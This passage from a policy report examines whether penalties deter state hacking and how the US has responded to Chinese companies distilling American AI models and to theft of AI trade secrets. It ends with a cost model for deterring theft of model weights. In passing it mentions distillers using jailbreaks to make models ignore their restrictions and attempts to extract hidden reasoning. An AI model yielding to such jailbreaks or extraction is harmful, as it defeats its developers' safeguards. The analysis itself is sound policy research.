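These problems affect evidence of public events, such as an arrest or an ally's statement, less than other evidence, because researchers can confirm that those events happened without estimating how many hacks went undetected.

The evidence that penalties stop states from hacking is weak. The best example is still China's restraint over commercial theft, which had several causes and did not last. The evidence is a little better for individual hackers and companies. In November 2017 American prosecutors charged three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese company that researchers had linked to the MSS. The company disbanded about a month later, but its hackers were free to find other work, and the MSS had other contractors.

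There is better evidence that exposure makes hackers pause and change their tools. In an example from Egloff and Smeets, the Swiss government published technical details of an operation by a group called Turla, which may have forced Turla's developers to start again. They point out that exposure does a lot of damage to a service that has spent millions on previously unseen software, but very little to one that relies on common tools. The replacement tools may also be harder to detect than the old ones, so exposure doesn't always help the victim.

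Charges could make states less likely to use contractors, or more likely. Hinck and Maurer suggest that publicly naming a contractor makes them less attractive to an intelligence service, and that other hackers may refuse the work. But a government embarrassed by charges against its own officers can hire outsiders and deny knowing them. China moved much of its economic spying from the army to the MSS and its contractors after 2014, though its military reforms may explain this just as well as the charges do. Iran already relied heavily on contractors and loosely controlled groups, and none of the charges that Hinck and Maurer studied named an Iranian official.

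Charges limit travel for people who take the risk of arrest seriously. Some who didn't are now in American custody or have been in the past. In June 2014 Canada arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had told military hackers which files on American military aircraft to steal. The case drew little public attention, but the former Justice Department official John Carlin later wrote that it had a large impact on Chinese thinking. Carlin had reason to favor his old department's work, but it is plausible that Su's detention worried Beijing more than charges against five officers who were safe at home.

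Allies have also joined the United States in publicly accusing states, which is the best documented effect of American pressure. When American prosecutors charged the APT10 hackers in December 2018, twelve allied governments criticised China too, with the indictment as published evidence. In 2020 Hinck and Maurer could not find any American ally that had publicly charged hackers with working for a foreign state. In 2024 a Ukrainian court sentenced two FSB hackers in their absence for more than 5,000 attacks. France, which had long avoided such accusations, publicly blamed the GRU for the first time in April 2025. None of this shows that hacking fell as a result. A larger coalition could eventually impose heavier penalties, but so far its members have mostly issued statements.

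### Do small penalties add up?

Commentators have argued about whether penalties change states' behavior since the early American charges. Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams wrote in Lawfare, a national security law publication, that the strategy of charging Chinese hackers had failed. They pointed to the new charges of 2017 and 2018, which would have been unnecessary if the theft had stopped. Carlin defended charges as one of several tools the government should use together. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Carlin did not claim that charges would be enough by themselves.

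There is a strong case that the penalties on Russia have been mostly symbolic. In *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026) studied the criminals, contractors and volunteers who hacked for Russia during the war in Ukraine, concentrating on 2022 to 2024. They reviewed police operations, sanctions, prosecutions and expulsions, and found no public evidence that these measures together had changed Russia's reliance on such hackers. *War Without End*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, goes further and argues that Moscow treats Western pressure as confirmation that its methods work. If so, a mild penalty could even encourage Moscow.

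Hinck and Maurer mention an experiment in which Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for. A state that receives a light, predictable penalty after each hack might likewise come to see hacking as acceptable as long as it takes the penalty.

The argument for continuing to impose penalties is that a single sanctions designation achieves little, but a long series may achieve more. Each one gives banks and suppliers another reason to be careful, and each arrest discourages hackers from travelling. Gonzalo Saiz, who wrote RUSI's paper on sanctions, told Computer Weekly (*Effective cyber sanctions require a joined-up approach, says Rusi*) that sanctions can "complicate operations, raise costs, disrupt enabling infrastructure and signal collective resolve".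 Justice Department officials have said that if they brought no charges, hackers would conclude that they could act with impunity. Hacking might then have grown faster than it did.

The argument that penalties deter cumulatively is hard to disprove, because if hacking continues, its supporters can say that the pressure has not lasted long enough. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world*, want governments to treat deterrence as cumulative, but they concede that it is unclear whether past measures reduced the frequency, scale or severity of attacks. Hakmeh and colleagues also think that repeated penalties can have a deterrent effect over time, but they found that individual successes had not so far combined to weaken Russia's network of hackers.

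One possible test is whether contractors charge intelligence services more, as they should if sanctions and arrests made the work riskier. Leaked price lists such as i-Soon's might eventually show this, but one leak gives prices for only one company at one time.

### Companies that need banks and customers

Many researchers who doubt that sanctions can deter intelligence officers still think sanctions can hurt the businesses hackers depend on. A hacking group rents servers, registers internet addresses, buys software and moves money through cryptocurrency exchanges. The owner of a hosting company may depend on Western customers and a bank account. When a government sanctions him, his bank and suppliers tend to drop him rather than risk a fine. The hackers who used his servers must then find another company, which may charge more or be less reliable.

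RUSI found that contractors and service providers of this kind were more vulnerable than officers, and recommended that governments target these contractors and providers more often. Research on terrorism offers some support. According to Peters, sanctions have rarely changed terrorists' beliefs but have made it harder for them to raise and move money. Hakmeh and colleagues partly blame the limited results against Russia on the failure to target hosting companies, payment processors and exchanges.

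Governments have begun to follow this advice. In November 2025 Canada sanctioned companies that supplied digital infrastructure for Russian operations, the first time it had done so. The British and EU sanctions of July 2026 covered the people behind Lumma Stealer, a program that criminals rent to copy passwords from infected computers. Britain said Russia had used the stolen passwords for spying, according to Cyber Magazine's *Behind EU-UK Sanctions Against Russia Over Cyber Attacks*. Sanctions on the program's makers could therefore inconvenience Russian intelligence even if none of its officers are sanctioned, but it is too early to know whether they have.

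The best evidence that this approach can work comes from ordinary crime. LockBit supplied ransom software to other criminals, called affiliates, for a share of the profits. In February 2024 British, American and other police forces seized its servers, exposed its internal data and charged some of its associates. LockBit was soon back online, but affiliates no longer trusted it and its activity fell sharply. Sanctions explain only part of that decline, because the operation also involved seizures, charges and public ridicule.

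This may apply less to states. LockBit depended on its reputation with partners who could go elsewhere, while the GRU pays its officers a salary and can order them to continue. A careful spy also needs fewer outside services than a criminal business with hundreds of victims. Contractors fall somewhere in between. The case of Positive Technologies showed that a contractor can lose its Western prospects and still prosper if it has enough customers at home. The argument is strongest for companies that sell abroad or depend on foreign parts, as Fujian Jinhua did.

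Pressure on suppliers also has drawbacks for the sanctioning countries. According to a RUSI commentary, some sanctioned organisations respond by developing their own technology, which Western intelligence services find harder to observe and break into. Peters adds that heavy use of sanctions can drive customers towards cryptocurrency and poorly regulated banks, beyond the Treasury's reach.

### Disruption instead of threats

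Supporters of another approach, called persistent engagement, argue that governments have been pursuing the wrong goal. The best known are the American scholars Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett. US Cyber Command adopted the approach in 2018.

One view is that threats of punishment are better at preventing nuclear attacks than hacking. A nuclear threat succeeds if the other side never attacks, and both sides can see whether it has. Rival intelligence services, however, are in one another's networks every day. Hardly any single intrusion is serious enough to make a threat of severe punishment believable, but hundreds of small ones can add up to a large loss. States have in effect accepted that they will compete hard in this way as long as they stay below armed conflict. On this view, a government should spend less effort on threats and more on making its opponents'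 operations fail, by finding their malware, taking over their servers and sometimes breaking into their systems first.

Disruption of this sort can work without persuading anyone to stop. When Cyber Command cut off the Internet Research Agency's internet access on election day in 2018, the company's employees could not work, however little they feared American charges. Private companies can also help. In October 2024 Microsoft and the Justice Department seized 107 internet domains that a group working for the FSB had used to steal the passwords of officials, journalists and defence contractors. The FSB could register new domains, but it had to rebuild its operation while its targets were alert.

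Siebens and Pytlak, whose paper Microsoft funded, accept much of this description but not the conclusion. They argue that defence and disruption have not stopped the number of attacks from growing, and that states should also expect punishment for breaking agreed rules. They also point out that tools for defending forward are often indistinguishable from tools for attack. If Russia finds American hackers in its power grid, it can't easily tell whether they are watching Russian hackers or preparing to cut the power, and it may respond by breaking into the American grid.

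Penalties may be useful even if they do not deter governments. Siebens and Pytlak note that police enforce the law every day without expecting to deter crime once and for all. Hinck and Maurer similarly propose "persistent enforcement", in which prosecutors judge charges by how much they disrupt hackers rather than by whether they deter a government. In 2014, for example, the Justice Department unsealed charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian criminal, as an international operation took down his network of infected computers. The network had also been gathering information for Russian intelligence. Nobody arrested Bogachev, but he and the spies lost their access to the computers.

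Persistent engagement is no easier to evaluate than punishment, because its supporters also have to estimate how many attacks would have happened without it. It works better against some operations than others. Removing an intruder disrupts a spy who wants to read a ministry's emails for years, even if he later gets back in, but it doesn't stop a thief who has already copied the one file he needed.

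## What has followed accusations of stealing American AI technology?

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly accused another state of stealing the weights of a leading AI model. Such a theft may still have happened, because governments don't disclose many of the hacks they discover. Google's threat researchers warned in September 2026 that model weights had become valuable targets for spies and extortionists, according to CNN.

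The public record contains two close comparisons. One is a dispute over Chinese companies that allegedly trained their models on answers from American models. The other is the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied company documents while secretly working with Chinese firms.

### Answers, documents and weights

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger AI model a large number of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. The stronger model's weights never leave its owner's servers. The developer needs a decent model to start from and enough chips to train it, and ends up with only some of the stronger model's abilities. The owner may notice the traffic and close the developer's accounts before the copying is finished.

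An insider who takes documents can show a rival how a company builds its systems, but the rival must still find the engineers, chips and money to repeat the work. A thief who copies a model's weights has the finished product, and the owner cannot cut off the thief's access to it.

### Is distillation theft?

American officials and AI companies often call unauthorised distillation theft. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that it usually isn't theft under current law. Distillation doesn't copy a model's software code, which copyright might protect, and the model's answers generally have no human author who could own them. Patent law doesn't fit either. Trade-secret law is closer, but it protects only information that the owner makes a reasonable effort to keep secret, and anyone with an account can get answers from a commercial model.

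The main counterargument is that a company with thousands of fake accounts can learn things about a model that no ordinary customer could. Some distillers also use jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. An American appeals court let a trade-secret claim go ahead against a firm that had copied a rival's online insurance quotes in bulk. But that case also involved a private database and alleged copying of code.

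Sokhansanj accepted in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers obtained a model's full private reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they had. According to VOA, OpenAI has since reported stopping an effort to obtain its models' hidden reasoning, and traced some of it to people with ties to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. If OpenAI is right, the trade-secret argument is stronger than it was in July, at least for that attempt.

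Distillers may break the main American law against hacking if they use false identities to regain access after a company has blocked them, though ignoring a website's terms of service alone generally does not break that law.

These distinctions affect which penalties the United States can use. The trade-secrets act of January 2023 applies only to theft of trade secrets. The 2015 sanctions order, as Biden rewrote it, covers unauthorised access to a computer, but a company that had paid for its accounts would say it had permission. The Entity List, which was used against Fujian Jinhua, requires no proof of theft. Stealing a model's weights would raise far fewer legal doubts, because the owner keeps them secret and the thief has to break in or recruit an insider.

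American companies also distill each other's models. Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another. American officials therefore object mainly to the scale and deception of the Chinese campaigns, rather than to distillation itself.

### From Anthropic's complaint to a White House memorandum

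In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month OpenAI told members of the House of Representatives' China committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distill its models, Defense One (2026) reported.

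The White House responded on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the President's chief science adviser, sent government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it he accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). He did not name any companies. He promised to share information with American developers and help them improve their defences, and said the government would explore ways to hold the culprits accountable.

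A day later the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message (Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The Next Web noted that Trump was due to meet Xi three weeks after the memorandum. That may be why the White House left the companies' names out of the public text, though nobody has confirmed it.

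In a June memorandum, the president told the defence secretary and the director of the National Security Agency to work with companies to prevent the theft and copying of advanced models, according to Government Executive. Both memoranda relied mainly on deterrence by denial, and neither imposed a penalty.

### The Model Theft Act

In April, Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* described it as Congress's first significant step to address such copying. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify Chinese and other foreign entities that had extracted capabilities from American models, along with the networks that supplied them with false accounts. The government would publish their names, and a committee led by the Commerce Department would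 then vote on adding them to the Entity List. The President could also choose to freeze their assets.

Just Security defends this discretion because a president can offer to withhold penalties if the companies change their behaviour. Obama did something similar with China in 2015 and got a written promise. But Trump's administrations have withheld penalties during trade talks without getting any promise about hacking, so the discretion could leave the act unused.

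The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April, but it does not seem to have become law. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an article in a Brown University student journal, still called for the government to pass it. Members of both parties had meanwhile proposed a separate bill for federal guidance on distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the Model Theft Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

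### The listing of DeepSeek that never came

In June 2026 Reuters reported that a US government committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. The Trump administration had held off on adding them for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing (Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

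The delayed blacklisting of DeepSeek was probably not meant as a penalty for distillation. The committee had acted before Anthropic made its accusation, and the case against DeepSeek was that it had helped China's military and intelligence services, according to Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*. Still, a government that would not list DeepSeek for allegedly helping the Chinese army, and had reportedly dropped sanctions over Salt Typhoon in December 2025, was unlikely to list it for misusing chatbot accounts for distillation.

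### Six companies named

American agencies published their most detailed accusation on 8 September, about seven months after Anthropic's. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies believed the campaigns had begun by late 2024.

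According to the agencies, the Chinese companies bought access through "transfer stations", resellers that hide where a request comes from. When an American company blocked one route, their software switched automatically to another. They also saved money by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

The agencies wrote that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much weaker than saying Beijing ordered it. The agencies accused companies, so their advisory is not a public attribution to the Chinese state.

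The dates in the published evidence appear inconsistent. The agencies' list of American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released only in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or may have got some dates wrong.

They also claimed, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, that distillation was the core of the Chinese companies' AI development. That doesn't follow, since a company might collect millions of answers simply because they are cheap. Sokhansanj had already pointed out that DeepSeek, one of China's strongest developers, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February.

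The agencies recommended three defences: detecting suspicious accounts, subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, and sharing information about campaigns. They announced no penalties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for distillation that crossed "the line into IP theft". He could still decide that a particular campaign had not crossed that line. As in 2015, the United States threatened sanctions shortly before Xi was due in Washington. It does not appear to have sanctioned any of the six companies for distillation since.

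The Chinese embassy called the accusation a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that China's progress reflected its own scientific strength and that the two countries should cooperate. Moonshot had already said in July that its Kimi K3 model improved because of changes to its design. China does not seem to have retaliated beyond making statements.

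Public accusations had not ended the distillation either. In September Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges that it connected to suspected campaigns by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. That was about twelve times its February figure. The true increase could be much smaller, because Anthropic may have become better at spotting distillers and the two counts cover different companies.

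### Linwei Ding's sentence

Ding allegedly moved more than 2,000 pages of Google's trade secrets to his personal cloud account. He downloaded files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. While still at Google, he had secretly joined two AI companies in China. One of them, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which he founded in 2023, developed software for training AI models.

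American prosecutors charged him in 2024. His lawyers argued that the documents did not count as trade secrets and that nobody had shown he meant to use them to benefit his company or China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

The judge later dismissed the economic espionage counts and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, the Associated Press reported. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. Unlike ordinary trade secret theft, economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Unless prosecutors win their appeal, no conviction in this case connects the theft to the Chinese state.

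Ding received a much lighter sentence than Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer whom another American judge sent to prison for 20 years. Police could arrest Ding because he was living in the United States. If a state recruited someone like him to copy model weights, the agent would take nearly all the personal risk.

### Sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese venture firm MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It used the trade-secrets act for only the second time. The department said Ding had advertised his experience at Google and claimed that Zhisuan could reproduce Google's AI infrastructure. It accused MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan start-up money in return for a stake.

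Press reports did not make clear exactly what the sanctions forbid. The Straits Times reported that they may include a freeze on the five companies' American assets and restrictions on banking. The act lets the government choose from a wide range of penalties, and sanctions without a full asset freeze could leave most of the companies' business unaffected.

MiraclePlus has more to lose than a military hacking unit. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, built it from the Chinese branch of Y Combinator, an American programme for start-ups. Two companies it has backed are considering listing in Hong Kong. Even if the sanctions don't cover those companies, banks and foreign investors might become warier of MiraclePlus itself. No figure for its losses is public.

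MiraclePlus denied ever investing in Zhisuan. It complained that the sanctions had come without warning and said it was in talks to have them lifted, hoping to settle the matter through "candid communication". It presumably wants them lifted because it expects them to harm it.

China's commerce ministry declared its "firm opposition" and promised "necessary measures" without saying what they would be. It also said that China's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

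The case is the clearest example so far of an American penalty for stealing AI technology, because the United States would not have imposed the sanctions without the theft. But it imposed them more than two years after prosecutors charged Ding, and the targets were a start-up and its alleged backers, none of which it accused of acting for the Chinese state.

### Licences for rented chips

An American rule that took effect on 19 November could hurt Chinese AI companies far more. American export controls had long restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in foreign data centres. The new rule is meant to close this gap. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced it in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

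The rule requires a licence for advanced American chips in any data centre in the world that provides a company based in China with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a developer would normally use to train a flagship model. The following details come from National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026):

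- Linked data centres count together, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work among them.
- The rule also covers access through a middleman.
- It can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to a restricted customer.

Operators that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The rule also removed an export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Biden administration wrote that control in January 2025, but no administration ever enforced it. Its removal makes little difference to theft, since thieves would have ignored the licence requirement.

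The new rule may be challenged in court, because the bureau had previously advised that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power and had asked Congress for a law to change that. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also suggests there was disagreement within the government, because the bureau made the unusual announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

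### Did the rule punish copying?

The rule may be connected to distillation. Bessent's department helped write it two months after he threatened sanctions over distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, had also urged the government to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. A company that has collected millions of answers still needs chips to train a model on them.

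But stronger evidence suggests that the rule was a separate export control. In its announcement, the bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls, and did not mention distillation. The text calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule came amid wide concern about advanced chips reaching China (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

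The rule also treats companies that distilled American models the same as companies that never did. A Chinese developer that stopped distilling them would still need permission to rent the chips. The United States would probably have introduced the rule even if nobody had distilled anything, so little or none of its burden is an added penalty for copying.

The same caution applies to Alibaba. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, to the Entity List along with six other companies in South-East Asia. Alibaba was one of the six companies named in the September advisory, but the department's stated reason for the listing was the risk that Apex would divert restricted chips. Alibaba said Apex had never done so and that it would fight the listing by all legal means, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore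 subsidiary*. An American judge had blocked certain Pentagon restrictions on Alibaba a month earlier, which gave it some reason for confidence.

### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that two of the accused companies were having trouble with their next models. The story, which The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the companies. They described two causes, only one of which had had much time to take effect.

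| | Z.AI's GLM-5.5 | Moonshot's Kimi K4 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier schedule | November 2026 | About January 2027, judging by Moonshot's usual six-month interval |
| Effect so far of American companies' blocking | One cause of the missed November date; Z.AI then hoped to finish by the end of the year | Some slowing, of unknown length |
| Expected effect of the computing rule | Release in early 2027 or later | Release around mid-2027 if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing |

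Z.AI would have missed its November date even without the rule. The delay due to blocking may be only a month or two, and the source said blocking was only part of the reason for it. Developers often release models late for ordinary technical reasons. The longer delays are forecasts, and the one for Moonshot assumes the worst case. Moonshot is looking for more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The Commerce Department will consider licence requests case by case, so some foreign operators may be able to keep serving Chinese customers.

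Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that blocking access to American models' answers tends to slow the smaller updates between flagship releases, because those answers are most useful for refining a model after its main training. He expects chip limits to matter more for flagship models, because the main training needs enormous computing power.

American companies could have blocked distillers without any public accusation, so the resulting delays are not a penalty for being named. They are still the best evidence in this dispute that anything has slowed the copying. According to one of Reuters' sources, Moonshot has partly worked around the blocking by distilling Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to distill. Switching would be harder if the companies shared information about suspicious accounts, but Just Security found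 that they were cautious about doing so because they were unsure what competition law allowed.

The rule may also make later penalties less effective. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely heavily on overseas data centres, while Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use its Chinese-made chips. Chan expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen for now. But if Chinese developers learn to train their best models on domestic chips, the United States will have less to withhold the next time it accuses them of copying.

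## How costly would a penalty have to be to deter the theft of AI model weights?

A state that is thinking of stealing a model's weights has to compare what it would gain with what the theft would cost, including any penalty. If it cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, the theft pays when

**s × G > K + d × a × r × C**

where:

- s is the chance that the theft succeeds
- G is the gain from having the weights
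- K is the cost of the operation
- d is the chance that the victim detects it
- a is the chance that, after detection, a government publicly blames the state
- r is the chance that, after blaming the state, the government penalises it
- C is the added penalty, the loss the state would have avoided by not stealing.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are worth $2 billion to the thief, and that the operation costs $50 million and has an even chance of success. The thief can then expect to gain $950 million on average (half of $2 billion, minus the $50 million cost). Suppose also that the thief has a 90% chance of being detected, an 80% chance of being publicly blamed if detected, and a 60% chance of being penalized if blamed. The overall chance of a penalty is then 43% (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6), so the penalty would have to cost the thief about $2.2 billion to cancel out the expected gain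 ($950 million ÷ 0.43).

If the thief is certain that the victim's government will find out and accuse it, the break-even penalty falls to about $1.6 billion. The drop is only 28% because the government may still impose no penalty after the accusation. If the penalty were certain too, $950 million would be enough.

### What a theft costs and how often it might work

All the numbers in this example are guesses, but *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, gives some evidence on how realistic they are. It sorts hacking operations by their resources. A standard operation by a leading state agency uses about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million, while a top-priority one uses about 1,000 people for several years and up to $1 billion. If the theft cost $1 billion, an even chance of gaining $2 billion would only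 break even on average, even without a penalty. But the report warns against pricing an attack as if the state had to develop every tool from scratch, since states reuse their tools.

Experts who rated 38 ways of attacking an AI company gave a top-priority state operation more than an 80% chance of success with many of them. Those ratings assume the company has only basic security, and success means getting one step closer to the weights. A thief who needed three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of working, would reach the weights about half the time.

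A leading AI company should be harder to break into than that. Still, Nevo and colleagues thought in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that the necessary defences might take five years to build. A state can also try more than once. If it makes two independent attempts, each with a 50% chance of success, it has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, although a victim that detects the first attempt will probably make the second harder.

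Better security would reduce the necessary penalty. If the chance of success in the example falls from 50% to 10%, the break-even penalty drops from $2.2 billion to about $350 million. At 2.5%, the theft isn't worth attempting even if nobody punishes it.

The example probably overstates the chances of detection and public blame. Many national security experts told the RAND researchers that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew about had never become public. If victims detect half of all thefts and governments publicly blame somebody for a fifth of those, the break-even penalty rises to about $16 billion.

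### How much is a stolen model worth?

One way to estimate the thief's gain is to estimate what it would otherwise have spent on training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the cost of a large training run at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection that it will pass $1 billion by 2027. These figures exclude the research and failed experiments that come before the final run. OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent more than $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024, according to IAPS.

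A thief would not save all of that. Much of the research produced know-how that stays in the staff's heads and notes, although the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A later developer can also match an existing model for less than it originally cost. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continues, matching a model that cost $1 billion to train could cost about $500 million after eight months and $250 million after sixteen.

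The thief also gains time. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. IAPS puts the gap at about eight months for China's leading open-weight models. A Chinese thief who copied the best released model would therefore gain seven or eight months, after which Chinese developers would probably have caught up anyway. Copying an unreleased model would gain the thief more time. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the American lead depends on protecting such models.

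Some of the value would last longer than the lead, because the thief could use the stolen model to train its own models, as distillers do.

Judging by training cost and lead time, a stolen model could be worth between about $500 million and $10 billion. The lower figure is roughly what it would cost to match a $1 billion model seven or eight months later. The upper figure is just over half the $18 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic spent on research computing, so it would apply only if the thief gained nearly everything that one company had learned. The $2 billion in the example is a cautious guess within that range.

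### Running a stolen model

A thief needs chips to run the model, though far fewer than its owner needed to train it. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words it reads and writes), or less than $5,000 per billion. Newer models may cost more to run, but an intelligence service could still do a lot of work with one data centre, such as searching foreign software for flaws.

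A company that wanted to serve millions of customers would need many more chips. The United States has about 74% of the world's most advanced AI computing power and China about 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites. A shortage of chips therefore reduces the commercial value of stolen weights much more than their value to a spy agency.

### Break-even penalties compared with past ones

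The table shows how large the penalty would have to be, depending on the model's value and the chance of a response. The other numbers are the same as in the first example.

| Value of the stolen model | Penalty follows 20% of accusations | Penalty follows 60% | Penalty is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $1.4 billion | $460 million | $280 million |
| $2 billion | $6.6 billion | $2.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
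| $10 billion | $34 billion | $11.5 billion | $6.9 billion |

No accused state is known to have lost close to $2.2 billion because of a single hack. After SolarWinds, even the ban on buying new rouble bonds probably cost Russia less than $200 million a year. In the example, a 43% chance of losing $200 million is an expected loss of $86 million, less than a tenth of what it would take to deter the theft. American tariffs cost China far more, but Chinese hacking probably added almost nothing to them.

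The United States can impose losses large enough to deter a theft of weights. It imposed losses that large on Fujian Jinhua and Rusal, though neither was sanctioned mainly for hacking. Both were large companies that depended on foreign suppliers or customers, and a sufficient penalty would probably have to fall on companies like these.

The first column of penalties may be the most realistic for China, because the United States responded mildly to the Exchange compromise and Salt Typhoon.

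### Military advantage and the fear of falling behind

Money is a poor measure of a model's value to a government. An army that needs a better way to find flaws in enemy networks can't buy one from its rival at any price. If export controls prevent a country from getting enough chips to train a similar model, the stolen weights are also worth more to it than the cost of a training run.

The gain also depends on what the state expects to happen if it doesn't steal the weights. A government that believes its rival's AI will soon give it a decisive military advantage will count avoiding that as part of the gain. If this raises the value of the weights to $100 billion, the break-even penalty in the example rises to more than $115 billion, which no government is likely to impose over a hack.

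*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, makes a similar point about states racing to build AI far more capable than humans. If their leaders think they will either dominate or be dominated, the threat of mere delay or financial loss is unlikely to deter them.

But leaders may also be more cautious than the formula implies. MIRI notes that states often avoid risks, and may give up a gamble that looks favorable on average if it could end in a serious conflict. A much smaller chance of a penalty than the table suggests might deter a government that worried about losing access to foreign banks. Uncertainty about how powerful AI will become could make leaders reluctant to provoke a rival, or it could make them assume the worst and steal whatever they can.

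The formula is therefore useful for comparing policies, but not for predicting what a particular government will do. It shows how much the penalty needed for deterrence would fall if security improved or a response became more certain.

### Why a penalty can't get the weights back

A thief can copy the weights onto any number of machines, and the victim cannot check that the thief has deleted every copy. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked and its owner could not take it back. They cite models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

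The same is true of models that Chinese developers have trained by distillation and then published. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that sanctions on those developers can only discourage the next campaign, because published weights "cannot be unreleased".

A government can use sanctions to bargain with distillers. Just Security suggests easing the penalties if they stop their campaigns and dismantle their networks of fake accounts. American companies could partly check this from their own traffic. But after a theft of weights, there is no continuing campaign to stop. The thief could promise not to use the model, but outsiders would have trouble knowing whether it was doing so.

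Governments have also tended to respond slowly. The American sanctions for NotPetya took almost nine months. If a stolen model gives the thief a lead of seven or eight months, a response that slow would come after the lead had ended.

### Would a government respond more harshly this time?

The theft of model weights would probably draw a harsher response than earlier cases did, because American politicians of both parties treat the country's lead in AI as a matter of national security. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Model Theft Act 43–0, IAPS notes, and in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers whose models were built on "theft". They were reacting to distillation, which may not legally be theft. Stealing weights would be a more obvious offence and would probably do the victim more harm.

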